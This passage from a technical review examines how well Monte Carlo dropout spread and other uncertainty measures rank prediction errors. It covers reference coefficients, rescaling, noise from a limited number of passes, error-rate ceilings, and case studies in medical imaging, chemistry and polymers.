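4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The average is the reference coefficient, and the standard deviation over the repetitions shows how much it varies by chance.
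5. Compare it with the coefficient for the real errors.

They tried this on predictions of logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between an oily liquid and water. One of their models was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The standard deviation across the trees serves as the uncertainty, much as it does across dropout passes. With 150,000 training molecules and 5,000 test molecules, the observed coefficient was 0.14 and the reference was 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The forest therefore fell short of the reference, but by much less than a comparison with 1 would suggest. Even with this weak correlation, the typical error was nearly twice as large among the molecules with the highest uncertainties as among those with the lowest.

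Eight other forests, trained on 100 to 100,000 molecules, had coefficients of 0.10 to 0.13, compared with reference coefficients of 0.18 to 0.20. From the smallest training set to the largest, the typical error fell from 1.29 to 0.75, but the coefficient hardly changed.

The table adds two other kinds of uncertainty. One is the distance in a neural network's internal representation between a test molecule and its ten nearest training molecules, converted to a standard deviation. The other comes from an evidential network, which outputs an uncertainty alongside its prediction. Ionization energy is the energy needed to remove an electron.

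| Uncertainty | Predicted quantity | Observed | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | logP | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Distance | logP | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Distance, rescaled | logP | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Evidential network | ionization energy | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Distance, rescaled | ionization energy | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The evidential network has the highest coefficient in the table but falls 0.15 short of its reference. The distance signal for the same quantity gets only 0.22, which is within one standard deviation of its reference. The evidential network still ranks its errors better, but its largest uncertainties are far too large, so they imply a bigger difference between good and bad predictions than the errors show. The observed coefficient measures how well a signal ranks errors, and the gap between it and the reference tests whether the sizes of the uncertainties fit the errors.

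An observed coefficient above the reference, as in the second row, is also a sign that the standard deviations are the wrong size. The distance signal's standard deviations covered too narrow a range. Rasmussen and colleagues had calculated each variance as a constant plus a multiple of the distance, and their fitting method did not allow a negative constant. When they allowed one, the range widened and the reference rose to 0.24. The observed coefficient stayed at 0.23 because the order of the standard deviations had not changed.

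#### The shape of the errors

The simulation assumes normal errors, but real errors often have heavier tails. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, tested how much this matters on nine published datasets from chemistry and materials science. In seven or eight of them, the errors divided by their stated uncertainties were clearly not normal. Pernot computed each reference value with normal errors and again with errors from a Student's t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom.

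The heavier tails lowered the references by only 0.01 to 0.02. For one set of molecular energies, the reference fell from 0.37 to 0.35, and the observed coefficient was 0.31. Pernot nevertheless concludes that if the distribution is unknown, one can check only that the coefficient is positive. That seems too strict for these data. The observed coefficient differed from both references by at least 0.04 in seven of the nine datasets and was compatible with both in the other two, so the choice of distribution did not change any of the conclusions. It could matter in a large test set where the gap between the observed coefficient and the reference is only a few hundredths. A sensible precaution is to compute the reference for both distributions and distrust any gap that is not clearly larger than the difference between the two references.

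Pernot also recommends comparing the reference with a bootstrap confidence interval for the observed coefficient, instead of relying on the variation between simulations, which does not account for chance in the real errors.

### Rescaling the dropout spread

Scaling every standard deviation by the same factor does not change the reference coefficient. If they are all ten times too small, the simulated errors shrink by the same factor and keep their order. Only the ratios between the standard deviations matter, and raw dropout spread usually gets these wrong because it leaves out noise in the data and shared error.

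Suppose the dropout standard deviations range from 1 to 4 months, and every error also has an independent part, with a standard deviation of 5 months, that the passes do not capture. The standard deviation of the full error then ranges from √(1 + 25) = 5.1 months to √(16 + 25) = 6.4 months. Between the two X-rays at the ends of the range, the ratio of standard deviations falls from 4 to 1.26, and the probability that the X-ray with the larger spread has the larger error falls from 0.84 to 0.57. A reference coefficient based on the raw spread would therefore be much too high, and the dropout spread would seem to rank errors badly even if no other signal could do better.

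The remedy is to rescale the spread before the simulation, using data separate from the test set. One method that Rasmussen and colleagues suggest works as follows:

1. Sort the predictions by standard deviation and divide them into groups.
2. In each group, compute the root mean squared error and the square root of the average variance.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the first from the second.
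4. Apply this line to every standard deviation in the test set.

For the random forest with 150,000 training molecules, the fitted line had a slope of 0.69 and an intercept of 0.23. The line would turn a standard deviation of 0.3 into 0.44 and one of 1.2 into 1.06, reducing their ratio from 4 to 2.4. The smaller ratio would lower the reference, so at least part of the gap between 0.14 and 0.21 comes from the scale of the uncertainties rather than their order.

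Rescaling that preserves the order does not improve the ranking, as *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes. Isotonic regression, a common rescaling method that fits a step function, is a partial exception because it gives all predictions on the same step the same value, and these ties can change the coefficient.

A signal can agree with the reference after rescaling and still be useless. If the spread is unrelated to the errors, the fitted line is almost flat and the rescaled uncertainties are nearly equal. The reference then drops to about zero, which is also the coefficient the spread gets. A match between the two coefficients therefore shows only that the uncertainties are about the right size. How well they separate good predictions from bad ones depends on how far above zero both coefficients are.

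### The range of the test set

The same model can get very different coefficients on different test sets. Rasmussen and colleagues trained an evidential network on 50,000 points from the curve y = x³ plus noise, with x between −4 and 4. The coefficient was 0.05 on 1,000 test points from the same range and 0.65 on 1,000 points between −6 and 6, a third of which lay outside the training range.

The reference coefficients were 0.27 and 0.65. The higher measured coefficient is therefore as high as the stated uncertainties allow, but it does not show that the network can rank errors on familiar inputs, and inside the training range it barely could. Rasmussen and colleagues attribute the gap between the measured and reference coefficients there to overly large uncertainties near the edge of the range.

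This makes it easy to get a high coefficient by adding difficult inputs to the test set. Adding them can be legitimate, for example when a hospital expects to receive some X-rays of adults by mistake and wants to know whether the spread would flag them. But the resulting coefficient does not apply to a hospital that receives only children's X-rays, and coefficients from different test sets are not comparable without the coefficient a perfectly calibrated signal would get on each set. For yes-or-no errors, the share of wrong answers in the test set also limits the coefficient.

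#### Pooling two groups

A mixture of easy and hard inputs can produce a high coefficient even if the spread cannot rank the errors within either group. Suppose half of 1,000 X-rays come from a new scanner and half from an old one that blurs images. Every X-ray from the old scanner has a larger spread and a larger error than every X-ray from the new one, but spread and error are unrelated within each scanner's images.

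On both lists, the new scanner's images take ranks 1 to 500 and the old scanner's take 501 to 1,000. The two groups' average ranks are about 250 and 750, each 250 from the overall average. Because the two lists' rankings are unrelated within each group, the average product of the rank deviations is 250² = 62,500. The variance of the ranks from 1 to 1,000 is about 1,000²/12 = 83,333. The coefficient is therefore 62,500/83,333 = 0.75.

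If the harder group makes up a share p of the test set, the same calculation gives 3p(1 − p), which is 0.27 when p is a tenth and 0.67 when p is a third. In the experiment with the cubic curve, a third of the wider test set lay outside the training range, and the coefficient was 0.65. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs could account for almost all of that coefficient.

Whether 0.75 is misleading depends on what the user already knows. If nobody recorded which scanner took each image, the spread identifies the images that need checking. If the scanner was recorded, the spread adds no information, and a doctor who has time to check only some of the old scanner's images would do just as well choosing them at random.

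Weather forecasters have this problem when they pool data across places and seasons. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, point out that the largest spreads in temperature forecasts come mostly from winter over land at high latitudes, and the smallest from summer over tropical and subtropical oceans. A pooled comparison of spread and error therefore mainly reflects place and season. They recommend estimating the relationship separately for each place and season, then averaging the results. The same approach works for scanners or hospitals, with a reference coefficient for each group. A single reference coefficient for the pooled data does not solve the problem, because the differences between groups raise that coefficient too.

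### Noise from a limited number of passes

The simulation also treats each standard deviation as exact, which ignores the noise from a limited number of passes. If the outputs are normally distributed, the relative error of the standard deviation is about

1/√(2(T − 1))

where T is the number of passes. This is half the relative error of the variance, so 24% for 10 passes and 10% for 50.

Such errors pull the correlation towards zero. Spearman gave a correction for this in 1904. It uses the reliability of a measurement, which is the share of its variance that comes from real differences and not from noise:

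observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the spread × reliability of the error)

If the children's true ages are exact, the second reliability is 1 and only the reliability of the spread matters. The noise in the spread is proportional to the standard deviation, so it is easiest to work with logarithms, which leave the ranks unchanged. Suppose the real standard deviations vary by about 30% across the test set. With 10 passes, the noise is about 24%, so the reliability is 0.30²/(0.30² + 0.24²), or about 0.62, and its square root is 0.79. The correction was designed for ordinary correlations and is only approximate for ranks.

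| Passes | Relative error of the standard deviation | Factor if real values vary by 30% | Factor if real values vary by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.97 | 0.81 |

A coefficient that would be 0.31 with unlimited passes is about 0.24 with 10 and 0.29 with 50. The drop is much larger if the real spreads are nearly equal. *FFR* reported an average of 0.333 for dropout using 10 passes, so more passes might well have given a higher one.

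The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* states that merely increasing the number of observations does not remove this kind of loss. More test X-rays only make the estimate of the reduced coefficient more precise. Only more passes per X-ray reduce the noise in the spread.

To measure the reliability, a researcher can run two separate batches of passes on every test input and correlate the logarithms of the two standard deviations. If two batches of ten have a correlation of 0.62, a coefficient of 0.24 from one batch corresponds to about 0.24/√0.62 = 0.30 with unlimited passes. The corrected value shows whether a low correlation comes from noisy measurement or from a real lack of relationship, but Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* notes that it is not suitable for significance tests and does not improve the measurement itself. A hospital that runs ten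 passes per X-ray still gets the ranking that goes with 0.24, though it can use the corrected value to decide whether to run more passes.

#### The effect in weather forecasts

Spaeth and Roberts studied the same problem in weather ensembles, where each forecast plays the part of a pass. They simulated 200,000 cases in which the truth came from exactly the same distribution as the forecasts, so that the system was perfect by construction. They then fitted a line that predicts the squared error from the variance. With unlimited forecasts per case, its slope would be 1. With a limited number, the slope equals the reliability of the variance:

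slope = variance of the true variances / (variance of the true variances + variance of the noise)

In one of the paper's settings, where the true variances differed moderately between cases, the reliability is 0.24 for 11 forecasts, 0.61 for 51 and 0.89 for 250. A correlation shrinks less, because it is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, but with 11 forecasts it would still lose about half its value.

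Spaeth and Roberts also show how to estimate the expected slope without observations. The forecasts for each case can be used to estimate how much their variance would change in another draw of the same size. Averaging this over all cases gives the noise term, and the rest of the variation in variance across cases is real. They applied the method to nine-member ensembles of temperature forecasts four weeks ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over about 85% of the globe, the actual slope did not differ significantly from the slope expected of a perfect ensemble of that size. The slopes differed from 1 mostly because the ensembles were small, so comparing them with 1 would have made the forecasts look worse than they were.

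Pernot similarly advises not plotting errors against uncertainties that are each estimated from fewer than 30 values, because noise in the uncertainties distorts the plot too much.

#### Correcting the reference coefficient for noise

Noise in the spread lowers the observed coefficient but raises the reference coefficient. Suppose all X-rays have the same true standard deviation. With ten passes, the estimates still vary by about 24%, and a simulation that treats them as exact gives a reference of about 0.25. The observed coefficient would be close to zero because the true standard deviations don't differ. The gap would look like a failure of the method, although it comes entirely from using only ten passes.

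A simulation that includes the passes avoids this. Grimit and Mass used one for weather ensembles of 2 to 50 forecasts. For each case, they drew a true standard deviation, then drew a small set of forecasts and the truth from the same distribution with that standard deviation. They calculated the spread from the small set, as a real forecaster would have to. Repeating this for 10,000 cases shows the correlation a perfect ensemble of that size would get. To apply this method to dropout, a researcher needs to know how much the true standard deviations vary, which the two batches of passes can show.

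Spaeth and Roberts have a simpler check that should also work for dropout passes. They treat one forecast as the truth, calculate the spread and the error from the others, and repeat this with each forecast in turn. With dropout passes, this would give the coefficient to expect if the truth were exchangeable with the passes, including the noise from their limited number. It also doesn't assume normal outputs. However, the held-out pass contains neither the noise in the data nor the shared error, so for raw dropout the result would again be too high. Estimating the size of the missing error on separate data, then adding a random error of that size to the held-out pass, would correct for this. In the earlier example, that error would have a standard deviation of 5 months.

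## Classification and segmentation: rare errors and what was found

In classification a prediction is either right or wrong, so many predictions are tied in their error. When errors are rare, these ties keep Spearman's coefficient well below 1, even if every wrong prediction has a larger spread than every correct one. The same applies to segmentation, in which a network classifies each pixel of an image, for example as tumour or healthy tissue.

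### How the error rate limits the coefficient

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a larger spread than a randomly chosen correct one. Whatever the error rate, it is 0.5 if the spread is unrelated to the errors and 1 if the ranking is perfect. If a test set has n predictions, a share q of them are wrong, and no two spreads are equal, Spearman's coefficient can be derived from AUROC in four steps.

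1. All correct predictions share one error rank and all wrong ones share another. A correlation doesn't depend on which two numbers stand for the two groups, so 0 for correct and 1 for wrong will do. The standard deviation of these zeros and ones is √(q(1 − q)).
2. The spread ranks run from 1 to n, and their standard deviation is about n/√12.
3. The correlation between a yes-or-no variable and any other quantity is the difference between the two group averages, times √(q(1 − q)), divided by the standard deviation of the other quantity.
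4. The average spread rank of the wrong predictions exceeds that of the correct ones by n × (AUROC − ½).

Putting these together gives:

coefficient ≈ √(3q(1 − q)) × (2 AUROC − 1)

Suppose two of ten predictions are wrong and have spread ranks 8 and 10. Rank 8 is above seven of the eight correct predictions and rank 10 is above all eight, so AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. The formula gives 0.69 × 0.875 = 0.61, as does the exact calculation.

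The root is the highest value the coefficient can reach.

| Share of wrong predictions | Ceiling (AUROC 1) | Coefficient at AUROC 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.52 |

A coefficient of 0.15 is therefore close to perfect at an error rate of 1% but poor at 50%. Two classifiers whose spreads rank errors equally well get different coefficients if one makes more mistakes.

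Rare errors also make AUROC imprecise. If spread and error are unrelated and errors are rare, the standard error of AUROC is about 1/√(12 × number of errors). This gives about 0.09 for 10 errors and 0.03 for 114, however many correct predictions the test set contains.

### A weak coefficient on brain scans

The ceiling affects how to read the low Spearman coefficients in *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation*, which were 0.11 to 0.12 for all four ways of varying the training images. The researcher used a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, with a dropout rate of 0.3, ran 50 passes per scan, and measured spread as the variance of each pixel's tumour probability. The coefficients were calculated separately for each test scan and then averaged. The researcher concluded that variance is a poor proxy for segmentation error.

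Other figures in the paper allow an estimate of the error rate. In a sample of training images, tumours made up 1.66% of the pixels. Without any variation of the training images, the network found 77.9% of the tumour pixels (its recall), so the ones it missed were about 0.37% of all pixels. Of the pixels it marked as tumour, 85.6% were correct (its precision), so false alarms were another 0.22%. The total error rate is therefore about 0.6%, which gives a ceiling of 0.13. The measured coefficient of 0.11 is about 85% of the ceiling and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. The same estimate for the other three training variants gives 0.93.

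Two things could shift these estimates. The error rate varies from scan to scan, so the average coefficient is not the same as the coefficient at the average error rate. Ties in the spread matter more, because many background pixels may get nearly the same probability on every pass. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), for example, the median disagreement over 10 dropout passes was near zero. Ties raise the maximum possible coefficient, so the same coefficient implies a lower AUROC. If 80% of the pixels in a brain scan had exactly equal spreads, the estimated AUROC would fall from 0.92 to about 0.80, which is still a much better ranking than a coefficient of 0.11 suggests.

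The higher Pearson coefficients on the same scans, around 0.34, support this reading. At an error rate of 0.6%, a coefficient of that size means that the wrong pixels have an average variance more than four standard deviations above that of the correct ones. Spearman's coefficient uses only ranks, which discard the size of this gap, and this can explain why it is so much lower. Each coefficient is computed from the pixels of a single scan, so a few extreme scans can't account for the difference.

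Among pixels on the edge of the predicted tumour, the average Spearman coefficient was between −0.005 and 0.045, and Pearson's was just as low. Rare errors cannot explain these low coefficients, because segmentation errors concentrate at boundaries. If only 5% of the boundary pixels were wrong, a coefficient of 0.045 would mean an AUROC of 0.56, and a higher error rate would bring the AUROC closer to 0.5.

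The two results are consistent, because the average variance at the boundary was 9 to 20 times the average over the whole scan. The spread seems to locate the boundary, where most errors are, without showing which boundary pixels are wrong. This is of limited use, since doctors already know that the edge of a tumour outline is the doubtful part.

Even an AUROC of 0.92 leaves many false alarms when errors are this rare. A 256 × 256 scan would contain about 380 wrong pixels. If the spreads of wrong and correct pixels followed normal distributions of equal width after rescaling, a threshold that flagged 5% of the correct pixels would flag about 240 wrong pixels and about 3,300 correct ones. Only about 7% of the flagged pixels would then be wrong.

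#### Ranking whole images

Users often need to know which images have a bad outline, not which pixels are wrong. Outline quality is a continuous score, so the ceiling on the correlation for yes-or-no errors does not apply. In *Beyond segmentation accuracy*, Bricout, Hardman and colleagues (2026) compared each image's dropout variance over 20 passes with the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines. They used 162 ultrasound images of a phantom, an artificial test object with fluid-filled pipes. The Spearman coefficient was below 0.4 in absolute value for both variance and entropy, another measure of uncertainty.

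The network outlined the wrong pipe in four images. Bricout and colleagues looked for an entropy threshold that would flag poor outlines. The one they found caught 22 of 23 but also flagged nearly all the good ones, so a person would have had to review 99% of the images. They suggest that the variance was low because the test images closely resembled the training images, or because of the dropout rate and position.

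### Errors with no extra spread

In a study of lung tissue, the spread was no larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. Sunitha and Vellingiri (2026), in *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, trained a network to sort microscope images into benign tissue and two types of cancer. The prediction averaged over 20 passes was wrong for 114 of 2,250 test images. The mean standard deviation was 0.0261 for these errors and 0.0269 for the correct answers. The two distributions overlapped almost completely, and setting aside the images with the largest spread did not raise accuracy on the rest.

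Rare errors don't explain this result either. At an error rate of 5%, the ceiling on the rank correlation is 0.38, and 114 errors are enough to detect an AUROC of 0.6. The images are not fully independent because they are altered versions of a smaller number of originals, but that would not hide a strong relationship. One figure caption in the paper still describes a clean separation between errors and correct answers, although the main text withdraws that claim.

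Sunitha and Vellingiri blame their training method, which used three techniques that discourage confident outputs: a loss function that gives less weight to easy examples (focal loss), targets set slightly below certainty, and blends of several training images. The network was right 94% of the time, but its confidence scores were far lower. They argue that this training squeezed both the outputs and the differences between passes into the same narrow range for easy and hard images. They also suspect that the dropout changed the outputs too little because it acted only on the late layers.

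Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. The paper reports accuracy but not spread for the networks trained without some of these techniques. Focal loss alone is probably not the cause, because the brain tumour network also used it and its spread apparently ranked pixels well.

#### Lower uncertainty on wrong answers

Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, tested a network that detects coughs in sound recordings and found that its uncertainty was lower, on average, for wrong answers than for correct ones. They ran 20 passes on each of 12,161 recordings and calculated the entropy of the mean probability, which is highest when the mean is 0.5 and falls to zero as the mean approaches 0 or 1. Entropy averaged 0.451 for wrong answers and 0.571 for correct ones. Accuracy was 78.2% on all recordings but only 60.4% on the half with the lowest entropy,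 so that half contained about nine tenths of the errors. If errors were spread evenly within each half, AUROC would be about 0.24 and Spearman's coefficient about −0.37.

The decision threshold probably contributes to this, because entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 but the network reports a cough only above 0.7. The network classifies a recording with a probability of 0.5 as "not a cough", which is often right because only 22% of the recordings are coughs. False alarms have probabilities above 0.7 and therefore lower entropy, and the reported precision and recall imply that they made up about 82% of the errors.

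Solkhan and colleagues describe the result as Monte Carlo dropout giving lower uncertainty to errors, but the measure that was lower for errors was the entropy of the mean. The disagreement between passes was close to zero for both right and wrong answers, so it did almost nothing to distinguish them. Most of the false alarms were errors shared across passes. One of the researchers listened to a sample of them and found that 61% were speech, such as people counting or saying letters. The network confidently classified these short bursts of sound as coughs on every pass.

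The network's internal representation did contain a useful signal. Solkhan and colleagues measured how far each recording lay from correctly detected coughs in that representation. Among the recordings classified as coughs, this distance separated false alarms from real coughs with an AUROC of 0.86. However, the distance threshold that worked best on the validation half of the recordings rejected most of the real coughs in the test half.

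### Studies in which uncertainty found errors

The 2017 study of eye disease by Leibig and colleagues is still the best evidence for dropout spread. Accuracy on the remaining images rose steadily as they referred more of the uncertain ones to a doctor, and the gain over random referral was already clear with fewer than 2% referred. Their figures imply that the most uncertain 20% of images contained nearly 40% of the errors. The error rate was about 13%, so this result rests on some 7,000 errors. The improvement also appeared with a second network design, with a stricter definition of disease, and on a separate set of 1,200 images.

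Leibig and colleagues also examined which images had a large spread. Doctors had graded the disease from 0 (none) to 4. When the network had to separate grade 0 from the rest, grades 0 and 1 dominated the most uncertain images. When it had to separate grades 0 and 1 from the rest, grades 1 and 2 dominated. Images from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye were also more common among the uncertain cases. At one threshold they made up nearly 20% of the referred images and 8% of the others. The spread was therefore largest for borderline cases, which a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

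A more recent positive result is much weaker. Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, classified patient records into five groups from 12 measurements such as haemoglobin. They could not establish whether the records came from real patients. On 150 test cases with 100 passes each, the network made 10 errors. Keerthana and Hussain sorted the cases by entropy into three equal groups:

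| Entropy | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 3 |
| Medium | 50 | 1 |
| High | 50 | 6 |

They conclude that uncertainty is related to correctness, since 6 of the 10 errors (60%) fall in the most uncertain third. But if entropy were unrelated to the errors, at least 6 would still land in that third about 7% of the time. Three errors are in the most confident third, where a user would least want them. These counts give an AUROC of roughly 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.09, and a Spearman coefficient of only about 0.09.

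The paper's own summary measure gives a similar result. It averages the error rate of the retained cases over every possible number of discarded cases, which gives 0.0662. Discarding cases at random would give 0.0667 on average, the same as the overall error rate. Removing the most uncertain third does raise accuracy from 93% to 96%, but errors among the most confident cases cancel this gain in the average. The data don't establish whether the uncertainty estimates carry a useful signal of error.

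### Variance, entropy and mutual information

Several of these papers suggest replacing variance with another measure computed from the same passes. For a yes-or-no question with pass probabilities p₁ to p_T and mean p̄, the entropy of a probability is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and the two usual alternatives are:

- **Predictive entropy:** H(p̄), which depends only on the mean.
- **Mutual information:** H(p̄) minus the average of H(p₁) to H(p_T). It is zero if all passes agree, so like variance it measures disagreement.

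When the passes differ only slightly, mutual information is approximately s²/(2p̄(1 − p̄)), where s² is the variance, so it gives more weight to disagreement when p̄ is near 0 or 1. The table compares the measures for three invented pairs of passes.

| Passes | Mean | Variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.46, 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.0016 | 0.693 | 0.003 |
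| 0.01, 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.199 | 0.019 |

If the mean probabilities are calibrated and the threshold is 0.5, an answer with a mean of 0.50 is wrong half the time and one with a mean of 0.05 is wrong 5% of the time. Predictive entropy ranks these cases correctly. Mutual information gives the highest value to the safest answer, and variance gives that answer the same value as the second pair. Mutual information can therefore be worse than variance at finding wrong answers. It is meant to isolate what the model has not learned, but many classification errors come from cases that are ambiguous even for a well-trained model.

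*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) prefers mutual information to variance because, it says, variance is high near a mean of 0.5 even when the passes agree. This is true of p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, and of predictive entropy, but the variance over passes is zero whenever they agree. The largest possible variance over passes for a given mean does peak at 0.5, but so does the largest possible mutual information.

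The results give little reason to expect that a different uncertainty measure would help much. For Leibig and colleagues' networks, predictive entropy and standard deviation worked about equally well for choosing which images to refer. On the ultrasound phantom, entropy and variance were both weak. The brain tumour paper proposes entropy or mutual information for the boundary pixels but does not test them. Entropy seems unlikely to help much there, because the mean probability at the edge of a predicted tumour is close to 0.5 by definition, so entropy is nearly constant.

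It is unclear whether the disagreement between passes contributed anything in the eye disease study. Predictive entropy uses only the mean of the passes, yet it did as well as the standard deviation. The entropy of a single ordinary pass with dropout off did clearly worse, and for detecting mild disease it was worse than random referral until about 30% of the images had gone to a doctor. So the repeated passes were useful, but perhaps mainly because averaging them gave a better probability.

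### Where the successes and failures differ

The kind of error probably matters most to whether the dropout spread detects it. In the eye disease study, many of the uncertain images were borderline cases, where a small change in the network can move the answer across the threshold. The cough detector's typical mistake was a confident response to an unfamiliar sound, and dropping some units did not change that response. But borderline cases can't be the whole explanation, because Sunitha and Vellingiri's errors were almost all confusions between the two cancers, mostly near the decision boundary, and the dropout spread still missed them.

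The position of the dropout is another possible explanation. Leibig and colleagues' own networks had dropout after every convolutional layer (the layers that detect visual patterns), and the standard deviation reached 0.27 in one of their examples. The lung tissue network had dropout only after its convolutional layers, and its standard deviation averaged 0.027. But late dropout does not always fail, since referral still improved the results of Leibig and colleagues' second network, which had dropout only in its late layers.

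The size of the spread doesn't indicate how well it ranks predictions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) used 100 dropout passes to identify cell types from gene activity. On balanced data, the median standard deviation was 0.14 to 0.22, although 98 to 99% of the predictions were correct. The spread was thus large even for correctly classified cells, but it was still greatest for the misclassified ones. In the same study, dropout gave very small standard deviations on genetic sequences, but it ranked the sequences much as a deep ensemble did.

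Comparing papers cannot show which factor matters, because their networks, data and training all differ. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) changed these separately. They segmented real and simulated street scenes with three network backbones and compared dropout and other sampling methods with the best uncertainty measure from a single ordinary pass. The sampling methods gave no repeatable improvement over the single pass with any combination of dataset and backbone. When the task also required separating individual objects, such as two cars side by side, the sampling methods could be worse than a single pass at identifying badly segmented images. Smith and Ferrie recommend starting with the single pass in non-critical uses, because it takes far less computation and is sometimes better.

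## Regression: dropout spread measured against numerical errors

In regression, errors vary in size from one prediction to the next, so rare mistakes no longer limit how high the rank correlation coefficient can be. Dropout's coefficients are still modest, mostly between 0 and 0.4 for molecules and polymers. Papers rarely report the individual uncertainties needed to calculate a reference coefficient, so a rougher guide is the highest coefficient that another uncertainty measure reaches on the same test set. If that coefficient is 0.38, errors on that test set can be ranked at least that well, although two networks never make exactly the same errors.

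### Molecules

Chemists predict properties such as solubility from a molecule's structure to decide which molecules to make and measure. In *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020) compared dropout at rates of 10% and 20% to ensembles, learned noise (an extra output that predicts a noise variance for each input) and several other methods. They used five datasets, tested on 30% of each, and repeated the test on eight random splits. The ensembles had 16 members, and dropout used 16 passes.

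No method ranked the errors well on all five datasets. Learned noise and a random forest built on the network's internal features did best overall, and ensembles were close behind. Dropout was not among the best methods. Even for learned noise, the rank correlation averaged about 0.65 on one dataset and 0.1 on another. On the first, the quarter of predictions with the lowest uncertainty had a typical error 75% below that of the whole test set, while on the second, that quarter had a larger error than average.

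The second dataset contains measured lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for fat over water. The measurements have errors of up to about half a log unit and cover a narrow range, while the first dataset's values come from a formula and have no measurement noise. If the noise in the lipophilicity data dominates the prediction error and is about equal for all molecules, even a perfect signal would have a rank correlation close to zero. A coefficient of 0.1 on lipophilicity may therefore be less of a failure than it looks.

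Dutschmann, Kinzel and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale evaluation of k-fold cross-validation ensembles for uncertainty estimation*, ran a much larger comparison, on 32 datasets. They represented each molecule in four ways, which gave 128 cases. The dropout network used a 20% dropout rate in all three hidden layers and made 100 passes per molecule. They compared it with an ensemble of 200 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. The ensemble had the higher Spearman coefficient in 126 of the 128 cases, and dropout's was higher in the other two by only 0.041 and 0.026.

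This is the strongest evidence against dropout in regression, but part of the result may come from training each network in the ensemble on its own half of the molecules, because dropout passes share any error that comes from the choice of training molecules. The ensemble also took much more computation. It needed 400 trained networks for each case, because a network can only be tested on molecules outside its own half, while dropout needed ten. A smaller ensemble would probably have done nearly as well. Across all the model types that Dutschmann and colleagues tried, the median ensemble size at which one more member added less than 0.0001 to the coefficient was between 35 and 90, depending on the dataset.

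More accurate ensembles were not better at ranking their errors. The ranking was poor on one dataset where the predictions were good, and among the best in the study on another where the predictions were poor. The dataset affected the ranking more than the type of model or the description of the molecules did.

Changing the type of network can still reverse the ranking of the methods. In *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction*, Yin, Panapitiya and colleagues (2023) used 17,149 molecules with measured solubility and 77,547 with a computed redox potential, which describes how readily a molecule gives up electrons. They held back a random part of each set for testing. One network took calculated descriptors of each molecule as input, and the other, a graph network, took its atoms and bonds. The table gives Spearman's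 coefficients.

| Signal | Solubility, descriptors | Solubility, graph | Redox potential, descriptors | Redox potential, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Ensemble | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Learned noise | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

With descriptors, learned noise reached 0.38 on both tasks, and dropout fell well short of that, especially for solubility. With the graph network, dropout beat both other methods, but by only 0.11. Testing only one of the two networks would have led to recommending the wrong method for the other.

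### Polymers

A polymer is a long chain of repeated small units, and its properties are harder to predict than those of a small molecule. *POINT²* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicted ten properties with a dropout network (two hidden layers, a dropout rate of 0.2, 100 passes) and with a quantile random forest, which estimates the range of values that a polymer with a given structure could have. For both methods, the spread is half the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The table gives Spearman's coefficient for five of the properties, averaged over five ways of encoding the polymer.

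| Property | Test polymers | Dropout | Quantile forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass transition temperature | 1,442 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Melting temperature | 735 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Thermal conductivity | 316 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Density | 342 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Permeability to carbon dioxide | 151 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The forest had the higher coefficient in 47 of the 50 combinations of property and encoding, although the dropout network's average error was no larger than the forest's for any property. Xu and colleagues point out that the forest, unlike dropout, models the whole distribution of possible values. The forest's range therefore includes noise in the data. For density, dropout's coefficient was 0.11 and the forest's was 0.41, so dropout's low coefficient can't be explained by errors that were impossible to rank.

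The encoding also mattered. On the same 1,442 polymers, dropout's coefficient for the glass transition temperature ranged from 0.16 with one encoding to 0.42 with another. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, since the standard error at that sample size is about 0.03. For carbon dioxide, the five coefficients ranged from −0.09 to 0.18, and only the highest differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

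### Unfamiliar molecules

All these tests drew the test molecules at random from the same collection as the training molecules, but chemists mostly want predictions for new kinds of molecule. Hirschfeld and colleagues also split each dataset by scaffold, the core structure of a molecule, so that the test set contained rarer cores. With few exceptions, the coefficients were slightly lower than on a typical random split. Calibration worsened more in some cases. On the formula-based dataset, six methods were several times worse calibrated on the scaffold split than on any random split.

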